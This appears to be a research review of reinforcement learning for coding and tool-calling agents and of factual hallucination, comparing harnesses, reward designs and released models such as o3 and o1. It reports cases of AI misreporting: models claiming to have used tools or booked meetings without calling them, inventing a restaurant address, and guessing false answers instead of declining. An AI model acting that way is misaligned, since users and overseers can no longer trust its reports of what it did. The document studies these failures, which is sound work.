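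A more detailed signal can also come from another model. In one stage of training, Yang and colleagues use a teacher model to score every token. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2, the advantage is +0.69 if the teacher gave it 0.4 and −1.39 if the teacher gave it 0.05. On the 2025 AIME competition, this method raised the score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. The teachers specialized in mathematics, human preferences and a mixture of other skills, so the result does not show that the method works for repository repair. The method also requires a teacher that is already better at the task.

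Yang and colleagues returned to rewards from running tests when they trained agents in repositories. They allowed up to 200 turns and made 64 attempts at each problem, which raises the chance of at least one success. They discarded 90% of the problems that an intermediate model had never solved in 16 attempts. The finished model had an error rate of 49.8% under OpenHands, but they report no separate result for this training stage, so its contribution is unknown.

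### The same model in another harness

A harness decides which tools the model has, how it edits files and what it sees after each command. The same model can therefore perform differently in two harnesses. Du and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three of them. They also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team had produced from the newer Qwen3.6 model with imitation training and RL. The table gives error rates on SWE-bench Verified:

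| Harness | Qwen3.5, before → after RL in this harness | Qwen3.6 → KAT-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 36.0% → 29.6% | 32.6% → 33.0% |
| Claude Code | 37.6% → 31.8% | 36.6% → 33.2% |
| OpenCode | 42.8% → 33.4% | 39.4% → 35.2% |

Training lowered the error rate in all three harnesses when the model was tested in the same harness it had trained in. KAT-Coder had a lower error rate than its starting model in Claude Code and OpenCode but not in OpenHands. This is only a hint that some of the improvement depends on the harness, because KAT-Coder's training included more than RL and a difference of 0.4 points is negligible.

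Le, Cheng and colleagues tested the question more directly in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (September 2026). They collected 5,543 attempts at 183 tasks in four harnesses, then trained Qwen3-8B on them. They evaluated the trained model on SWE-bench Verified in the same four harnesses and in a minimal fifth one not used in training.

They also compared two ways of calculating advantages. Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B. If the trainer compares attempts only within each harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the trainer pools the harnesses, it reinforces what the model did in A and discourages what it did in B. Pooling gave every stored attempt a nonzero advantage, while calculating advantages separately left 55.1% of them at zero. But the extra signal may partly reflect which harness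 is easier to use.

| Change in success rate from RL | Separate harnesses | Pooled harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the four training harnesses | +0.48 points | +0.77 points |
| New harness | −0.03 points | +0.13 points |

On this evidence, almost none of the gain carried over to the new harness. However, the table can't give a reliable percentage for how much carried over, because the gains in the training harnesses were themselves barely measurable. For the pooled version, the confidence interval ran from −0.21 to +1.75 points. The experiment also cannot rule out a modest improvement in the new harness.

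The harness made a much larger difference than training did. The models in the study had an average success rate of 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. Le and colleagues also compared how often the model searched, edited, tested and took other actions. Changing the harness altered this mix at least 59 times as much as RL did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

These results apply to a weak agent that failed more than 90% of the time. It also learned from a fixed collection of old attempts, so it could not try new actions as it improved. When Le and colleagues refreshed the collection once, halfway through training, the result in the new harness hardly changed. A stronger model that trains on its own current attempts might retain more of its gains, but they did not test one. They also did not compare training in several harnesses with training in one, so we cannot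 tell from their results whether variety helped.

The Nemotron training offers slightly more encouraging evidence. Yang and colleagues trained the model to repair code without an agent, then tested it in a similar setting and as an agent in OpenHands. Its success rate rose by 2.4 points in the similar setting and by 1.0 point in OpenHands, about 40% as much. This would make sense if writing a correct repair depends less on the harness than navigating a project does. But the one-point gain could be due to chance, even though it was averaged over four attempts at each problem.

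A measured error rate applies to a particular combination of model and harness. Developers may therefore need to measure it again if they replace the editing tool or change how the harness summarizes a conversation, even if the model stays the same.

### Users in place of tests

Repository tests require someone to prepare the problems in advance. A company with a coding product can instead use its customers' reactions as the reward, as Cursor does for its Tab model. Cursor reports that this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

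Suppose, for illustration, that the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept 38.4% of them, still about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall by 30%, from 70 to about 49. The error rate among the suggestions shown would fall less, from 70% to 61.6%.

An acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the model made no suggestion when it could have helped. It also differs from a benchmark error rate because a benchmark tests the old and new models on the same problems, while Tab chooses when to make a suggestion.

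A Tab suggestion is short, and the user's response applies to that edit. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, works on longer tasks, where a user's reaction may depend on any of the agent's steps or on an unclear request. This may be why Cursor needs such large batches of data to train it. Averaging over more interactions reduces random noise, but halving the noise takes about four times as many interactions. Averaging does not correct a consistent bias, such as users' tendency to approve code that looks right but fails in a case they never try.

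## Tool calls: malformed requests, wrong arguments and invented tools

Whether tests or users supply the reward, an agent can act only by calling tools. The model writes a structured request, the harness runs it, and the model continues from the result. Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Maria at 3 p.m. on Thursday 9 April 2026, and the agent has a tool named `create_event`. A correct call looks like this:

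`{"name": "create_event", "arguments": {"title": "Meeting with Maria", "date": "2026-04-09", "start": "15:00"}}`

The call can go wrong in five main ways, and an outcome reward catches some of them more reliably than others:

| Error | Example | Can an outcome reward detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | A missing bracket makes the request unreadable | Usually, because nothing runs and the task fails unless the model tries again |
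| Wrong tool | The model searches the calendar instead of adding to it | Only if the model never makes the right call as well |
| Wrong argument | The date is 10 April | Only if the verifier checks the date |
| Nonexistent tool | The model calls `book_meeting` | Only if the model doesn't recover from the error message |
| Claimed use | The model replies that it has booked the meeting but made no call | Yes if the verifier checks the calendar, no if it judges only the reply |

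GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any bad tool calls, and such calls are common. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 attempts by coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 46.6% of the failed attempts and 32.3% of the successful ones. Its definition of a hallucinated call appears to include calls that rest on false assumptions about the environment, as well as calls to invented tools. Since these calls are more common in failed attempts, training should discourage them on balance, but the signal is weak because about a third of successful attempts also contain them.

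An outcome reward also doesn't measure whether the model used what a tool returned. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studied models that can call tools to zoom in on or otherwise process an image. Tools raised their accuracy overall, but in many attempts the model ignored the returned evidence or called tools in an incoherent order. The paper's hypothesis is that outcome-only RL causes this. Rewarding tool use directly can lead to unnecessary calls. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a call made one model call the tool much more often, even on questions it could already answer without it.

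### Gains that may come from better tool use

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL Agent*, describe NVIDIA software that runs agents' attempts separately from the training program. They tested it by training agents in several subjects:

| Agent | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository repair, 4 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 14.8% | 21.2% |
| Repository repair, 8 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 9.6% | 18.0% |
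| Repository repair, 14 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| Programming | Pass@1 on Codeforces problems | 23% | about 42% |
| Mathematics | Pass@1 on AMC competition problems | 40% | about 90% |
| Science | Average training reward | about 0.2 | about 0.65 |

The repair agents have only one score from before training and one from after. The other three agents have training curves, which rose steadily, and the science agent's reward was still rising after 60 steps.

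Zhang and colleagues write that the base model in the programming experiment at first struggled to use the file-editing tool and to check its work with tests. They also attribute the low starting score in mathematics to a lack of skill at solving problems with a tool. If so, part of the rise from 40% to 90% came from the agent learning to use the Python tool rather than learning mathematics. But they didn't count faulty calls, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from fewer tool errors.

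### Format errors fall first

Few studies report invalid calls at each training step. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) come close in *ToolRL* because they plot the format and correctness parts of the reward separately. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on 4,000 examples with known correct calls. With 512 examples per step and 15 passes through the data, a run lasts about 117 steps.

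A response earns one point for format if it has the required parts in the right order. Correctness runs from −3 to 3, depending on how many tool names, argument names and argument values match the reference. Before scaling, the calendar call can earn one point for the tool name, one for the argument names and three for the values. A call with the wrong date gets four of these five points, so its correctness score is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, and its total reward is 2.8 out of 4. A well-formed call that matches nothing gets a total of −3 + 1 = −2, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give both calls the same failing score.

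The format score rose markedly within the first 30 steps, about a quarter of the run. The models took longer to learn to choose the right calls, and they still made many mistakes at the end. Qian and colleagues tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool calls. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's error rate fell from 34.0% to 13.8% on calls checked by their structure, but only from 95.8% to 81.9% on multi-turn tasks.

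Training reward also predicted test results poorly. Models that first imitated 400 worked examples earned higher rewards during RL than models that did not, but they generally did worse on the benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.3% overall on BFCL with the imitation stage and 58.4% without it.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports error rates for successive checkpoints of one RL run on a test that changed the format of the tools' results. The error rate fell from 42.8% at step 40 to 25.5% at step 80, 18.1% at step 160 and 9.1% at step 240, then rose slightly to about 9.6% at step 280. The rate seems to be levelling off, but five points from one run are too few to establish the level at which it would settle.

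### Wrong arguments remain

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained an assistant for financial advisers and measured its tool-call error rate at each stage:

| Training | Tool-call error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Imitation | 38% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | 21% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with partial scores added together | 22% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with partial scores multiplied | 15% |
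| The same, then preference training | 14% |

The partial scores cover the tool name, whether the agent made all the required calls, and the accuracy of the arguments. If an agent invents a tool name but gets full marks on the other two, averaging the scores gives it two-thirds of the credit, while multiplying them gives it none. In this experiment, adding the scores worked no better than a pass-or-fail reward. That conflicts with ToolRL, where adding up separate partial rewards generally beat coarser versions, so a more detailed reward doesn't by itself guarantee fewer errors.

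Liu also classified 200 of the finished system's failures. Wrong argument values, mostly badly formatted identifiers and dates, made up 39%. Missing calls made up 26%, incomplete final answers 21%, invented tool names 9% and breaches of financial rules 5%. The share of calls that named a nonexistent tool fell from about 8% after imitation to under 1% after GRPO. However, the software listed the valid tools in every prompt and returned an error when the agent named an unknown one, so the drop can't be attributed to RL alone.

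This is weak evidence on its own, since it comes from one unaffiliated author and a private benchmark of 500 queries. The finished system failed 45 of them (9%), so the 200 failures must come from repeated runs or additional queries, and the paper doesn't explain which. But *SENTINEL* (2026) found a similar pattern in its trained agents. Picking the wrong tool was no longer their main problem, and most of their remaining errors were choosing the wrong item or argument, confusing records, missing steps and breaching policy.

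Training on tools that always work also leaves a model poorly prepared for tool failures. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) made tools fail temporarily and tested a model trained with the ToolRL method. In 808 failed cases, the model made a wrong call 428 times and no call 380 times, often telling the user to try again later instead. Training with simulated disturbances lowered the failures to 702. The reported percentages imply that cases with no call fell to about 240, while wrong calls rose to about 462.

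RL can also produce a new error if the training environment favours a habit that doesn't work with other software. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an experimental model trained in an environment that returned a result after every call. On BFCL, its error rate on simple calls fell from 13.2% to 5.5%. On tasks that required two calls in the same message, it rose from 30.5% to 99.5%, because the model had learned to make one call per turn. In 95 of 96 cases that the developers examined, it made the missing call on the next turn, so it could still do the work but would fail in a harness that requires both calls at once.

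### More reasoning, more invented tools

A suitable tool exists in all these tests except part of BFCL. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models without one. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

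The correct response is to admit that the tool is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers and counted one as a hallucination if the tested model called or claimed to have a missing tool, used the unsuitable one, or simply answered the question. The hallucination rate therefore combines invented tools with made-up answers. In one example, from before any of the RL under study, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

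Yin and colleagues then trained that model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require several tools. They tested it every 100 steps, and its hallucination rate rose along with its reward. They also compared released models with versions that reason at greater length:

| Comparison | No tool available | Only an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after tool RL with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
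| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after tool RL without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard → reasoning version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, standard → reasoning version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Qwen3-32B's increase with an unsuitable tool, for example, is about 12 answers out of 296. But Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, and the reasoning version had the higher rate in every pair on both tests. Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised the rate. Training on SynTool made the model worse at recognizing that it had no tool, even though its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

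### Is reasoning the cause?

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase comes more from reasoning than from RL in general, mainly because training without a reasoning step raised the rate much less. But the run without reasoning also learned less. Its task reward rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the run with reasoning reached 0.45. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the hallucination rate with no tool available rose by 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Reasoning still looks worse after this adjustment, but by a factor of about two instead of eight.

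The mechanism is also uncertain. After the mathematics training, the model's internal activity changed much more on requests for tools than on mathematics problems, which suggested damage specific to tool use. But after training on SynTool, it changed by similar amounts on both, according to an appendix.

ToolRL's results are a partial counterexample, because Qian and colleagues required the model to reason before every response. BFCL tests whether a model leaves an irrelevant tool alone and, separately, whether it makes a call when a relevant tool is available:

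| Model, before → after ToolRL | Leaves irrelevant tools alone | Makes a call when a tool is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% → 56.4% | 44.4% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.0% → 84.9% | 64.7% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7% → 76.7% | 76.5% → 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.1% → 62.2% | 77.8% → 94.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is the same one that got so much worse in *The Reasoning Trap*. With ToolRL, it improved on both measures. The smallest model began with a high score in the first column partly because it seldom called tools at all, and it lost that advantage once it learned to call them. (The percentages in the second column are consistent with only 17 or 18 questions, so they are rough.)

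A plausible explanation is that the two training sets reward different decisions. Every SynTool task requires tools, so declining to call one never earns a reward. ToolRL's training data includes examples that teach the model when to call a tool and when to respond directly. The tests also differ, since BFCL allows a model to answer without a tool, while *The Reasoning Trap* counts a direct answer as a hallucination.

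Longer reasoning made some models in ToolRL's experiments more likely to call irrelevant tools. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for length, the share of irrelevant tools that the model left unused fell from 56.4% to 4.5% for the smallest Qwen model and from 84.9% to 71.2% for the 3-billion-parameter one. For Llama it rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.8%. So reasoning can contribute to irrelevant tool calls, but its effect depends on the model and on what the reward encourages.

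Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on their trained model. Telling it not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide only lowered the hallucination rate from 90.2% to 87.5% when no tool was available. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers either said that the tool was missing or called it when it was available. DPO lowered the rate to 55.8%, still above the original 34.8%, and the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from two remedies. They didn't test including tasks without a suitable tool in the RL itself and rewarding the model for declining them.

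There appears to be no published replication or rebuttal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the findings to argue for training models to abstain, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

### When tool use collapses during training

Sometimes tool use breaks down altogether. Du and colleagues' older model stopped calling its tools, and its success rate fell from 23.0% to 1.4%. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, notes that RL algorithms that are stable on single-turn tasks often become unstable over several turns.

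*SimpleTIR* (2025) traces the problem to "void turns", in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. A failure in the last turns also counts against the sound turns before it, so the model gradually shifts to answering in one turn, where less can go wrong. *SimpleTIR* excludes every attempt with a void turn from the update.

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes the collapse to the control tokens that structure tool calls. RL can reinforce these tokens so strongly that the calls no longer work. Alternating RL with training on correct examples was more stable than doing both at once.

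Researchers disagree about whether the reward needs to change. *Turn-PPO* (2025) found that GRPO still crashed on a shopping test without the penalty for drifting from the original model and with more varied training batches. It replaces GRPO with a method that estimates a separate advantage for each turn. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) argues instead that simple outcome rewards are enough once the algorithm is stable. It also reports that the reward often declines before the collapse, which gives developers some warning.

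### Error rates in released models

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Large-3. It used prompts designed to provoke bad calls, so its error rates are higher than a typical user would see.

Hallucinated calls were much less common when the interface enforced a list of valid tools and arguments. When models wrote their calls as free text, 13% to 57% of prompts produced a hallucinated call, depending on the model. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and all eight of its errors were arguments of the wrong type. With the enforced list, the rate was 0% to 5% for all but the weaker models, and calls to invented tools fell from 34 to 3 across all ten models. Some of the improvement in the Claude models came from making no call at all, which isn't always the right response.

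Errors reappeared when an agent was connected to several tool providers. The models made 154 hallucinated calls when tools from different servers, sometimes with the same name, were in one list. Some of these calls came from leading models that had made few or none when they had a single list of tools and the interface enforced it.

These results can't show what RL contributed, because the ten models also differ in size, data and other training. They also don't show how reliably a model completes the same ordinary task over repeated trials. Size alone didn't help in the free-text test, where Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, did about as badly as models with 7 or 8 billion. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which tests agents on long, realistic tasks, suggests that tool errors matter in practice. For most models, attempts with more tool errors were less likely to succeed.

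Iyer recommends checking every call against the list of available tools and their permitted arguments before running it. This catches malformed calls and invented tools without any training. It can't catch values that are valid but wrong, such as a meeting booked for 10 April instead of 9 April. These were among the most common errors left after RL.

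## Factual answers: why o3 invented more than o1, and what came after

A harness can check a tool call against the list of tools that exist, but there is no such list for facts, so a model that invents someone's birthplace usually gets no error message. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report released with them in April 2025, shows that these reasoning models gave invented answers more often than an older one (OpenAI, 2025).

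PersonQA contains questions on publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA contains about four thousand factual questions with short answers. The system card gives the model's accuracy and hallucination rate on each test. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming that both are shares of all questions and that the model declined to answer the rest.

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined | Share of questions not answered correctly that got a false answer |
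|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

An earlier small reasoning model, o3-mini, had a hallucination rate of 14.8% on PersonQA.

### Knowing more and guessing more

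On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and about twice as many false ones. OpenAI attributes both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The figures fit that explanation, since o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 answered 63%. Of the additional 29 percentage points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were false, so the extra answers were right about 41% of the time, compared with 75% for the answers o1 gave.

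A hallucination rate therefore depends on how many answers the model lacks and how often it guesses when it lacks one. o1 lacked 53% of the answers and guessed in 30% of those cases, which gives a rate of 16%. If o3 had guessed as rarely as o1, its greater knowledge would have lowered the rate to about 12%. But o3 guessed far more often, and the rate rose to 33%.

The main problem for o4-mini was missing knowledge. It was slightly less likely than o3 to guess when it lacked an answer, but it lacked many more answers. OpenAI had expected this, because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since o3-mini was also small and had the lowest hallucination rate of the four.

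PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test, and the blogger Willison (2025) noted that the company had apparently shared no further details about it. He also doubted that the increase justified dozens of headlines. On the public SimpleQA test, the increase from o1 to o3 was only seven points, and OpenAI calls the effect there minor.

### Why released models cannot isolate RL

RL may not be the reason o3 invented more than o1. OpenAI used far more RL for o3, but o1 and o3-mini had also been through large-scale RL, and they had the lowest rates of invention. The models may also differ in their training data and in the model that RL started from, and o3 learned to use tools such as web browsing during its reasoning. OpenAI does not identify the cause and calls for more research.

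Isolating the effect of RL requires testing the same model before and after an RL training run, with the same questions and instructions. Much of the research that followed the o3 figures compared released models instead.

### Three proposed causes

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (NeurIPS 2025), Li and Ng argue that RL for reasoning raises hallucination rates. They compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on three tests, and the reasoning models did worse. However, only two of the six had been through large-scale RL. The other four were distilled, meaning they had learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One of these gave truthful answers to 6.9% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 36.7% for its ordinary counterpart, but this drop is evidence about distillation rather than RL.

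Another test, HaluEval-QA, asks the model which of two answers is correct. Random choice would score about 50%, but the same distilled model scored 11.6%, which is too far below chance for a lack of knowledge to explain. The model may have often failed to give a usable answer, in which case the score is a poor measure of how often it invents facts.

Li and Ng propose three causes, all of which assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The first is erratic updates. In the simplest RL algorithm, which doesn't subtract a group average, a model with success rate p gets no update with probability 1 − p and a large one with probability p. The spread of the updates relative to their average is

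√((1 − p)/p).

This is 1 when the success rate is 50% and about 10 when it is 1%, so learning on hard questions is unstable.

They also argue that the model has to vary its answers to find rare correct ones, and that more variety means more false statements. Finally, a model can become certain of a wrong answer, and the reward then doesn't move it towards another, as with GRPO's all-wrong groups.

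These arguments better explain why RL might fail to remove false answers than why it would add new ones. A model stuck on a false answer may have been giving that answer before training. The point about variety also fits poorly with the Berkeley researchers' evidence that RL narrows a model's range of solutions. And since the analysis divides answers only into right and wrong, it leaves out responses such as "I don't know."

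### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the ordinary reward for the final answer.

FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences so that, unlike ordinary GRPO, it penalizes an invented claim even in a successful solution. If an attempt has an advantage of +0.75, a sentence that contradicts the evidence gets −0.75 instead. In a failed attempt, a supported sentence gets a positive advantage.

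Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Model, before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA (Chinese) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
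| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

Some of this improvement could come from any RL on factual questions, so Li and Ng also trained the base Qwen model on the same data with ordinary GRPO. FSPO did better on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. It also did better than a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without changing individual advantages. Checking the reasoning therefore appears to help. Whether ordinary RL made the model worse is a separate question.

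Accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose as factual training questions were added, up to 2,000, but the runs with 4,000 and 8,000 did no better. The method also requires reliable passages for each training question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) calls this dependence on external knowledge a general weakness of RL methods for reducing hallucination.

### Does the order of training matter?

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, report that the effect depends on how developers train a reasoning model. They compared released models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier collection of factual questions. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives accuracy for the ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart in eight of their twelve comparisons:

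| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Imitation, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
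| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models that had imitation training followed by RL improved on both tests. The three RL-only models lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and the five imitation-only models lost accuracy on average. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

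But they measured accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as a failure, just like an invented answer. o3 was also more accurate than o1 on both of OpenAI's tests. DeepSeek-R1's improvement on SimpleQA therefore seems to conflict with o3's increased hallucination partly because the first result measures accuracy and the second measures invented answers.

The result also depends on the test. Li and Ng compared the same two models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and R1 did worse on all three of their tests. On TruthfulQA, R1 gave truthful answers 45.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for V3. A model can recall more facts and still repeat more misconceptions, so both results can be true.

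The comparisons also don't separate the effect of RL from that of the imitation stage. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues tested the same model with reasoning off and on, which shows the effect of reasoning while answering. The RL-only models come closer to a controlled test. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of the models themselves and that a stricter study would control the data and the length of training.

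To explain the losses, they looked for two faults in the wrong answers. A model may repeat the same flawed line of thought until it runs out of space, in which case it fails the question without inventing an answer. Or it may give a final answer that contradicts its own reasoning, as when a distilled model reasoned that Freddie Keppard had founded a band and then named Fred Hager. DeepMath-Zero repeated itself in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers and contradicted itself in 4.6%, compared with 5.6% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Even for DeepMath-Zero, more than three-quarters of the wrong answers must therefore have had some other cause.

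The researchers also asked each model each TriviaQA question ten times and measured its confidence by the share of answers that matched. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with RL only, up from 0.114 for its base model. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, the gap fell from 0.146 to 0.120. The evidence that RL-only training widened the gap comes from just one model.

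Their evidence from inside the models is less convincing. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, and they report that it worked less well on RL-only models. But the table of results probably contains the wrong numbers, because nine of the ten accuracy figures for the classifier are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, although random guessing on a yes-or-no prediction would be right about half the time.

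### Refusals before and after RL

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran the kind of controlled experiment needed to follow up on the o3 figures. They tested four models before and after training them with RL on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The test questions had no answer, so the right response was to decline. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

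o3-mini created these questions by removing or altering information in competition problems. In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The problem no longer says where the list starts. If it runs from 27 to 44, the erased number is 37, but a list from 18 to 52 gives 21 and a list from 1 to 69 gives 7. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

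Refusals fell for all four models on all three tests. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before RL and 8% afterwards. The table gives the refusal rates after RL:

| Model after RL | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
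| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, came from a set called SelfAware. The RL training used only math problems, so the habit of answering carried over to a subject the training had not covered.

Even before RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered about 70% of the unanswerable word problems, so RL reduced refusals that were already uncommon. The researchers also counted a refusal only if it used the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format. A model that explained in other words why a problem had no solution got no credit, so some of the measured fall in refusals could reflect a change in wording.

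A simple explanation is that declining never earned a reward, because every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer. When Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, three of the four models declined most of the unanswerable questions. This suggests that the reward and the choice of problems caused the loss of refusals, and that RL does not make it inevitable.

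### When a guess cannot lose

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general version of this explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument covers both the earlier stage of training on text and what happens afterwards.

Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as the rules of spelling. Birthdays do not, so a model can only remember the ones it has seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues relate the problem of producing true statements to that of recognizing them:

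rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of errors in telling true statements from false ones.

The sign ≳ means "at least approximately". If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it misjudges about half of them, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true.

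Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but the usual way of scoring answers discourages it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than declining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the repository-repair test SWE-bench, score answers simply as right or wrong.

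If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing is worthwhile only when p − L(1 − p) is positive, or when

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, the threshold is 75%.

The penalty for false answers also determines which of OpenAI's models did better on PersonQA. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 points per hundred questions and o1 scores 47. If each false answer loses a point, o1 wins by 31 to 26. They tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points. A developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer o3, which scores higher partly because it tends to guess.

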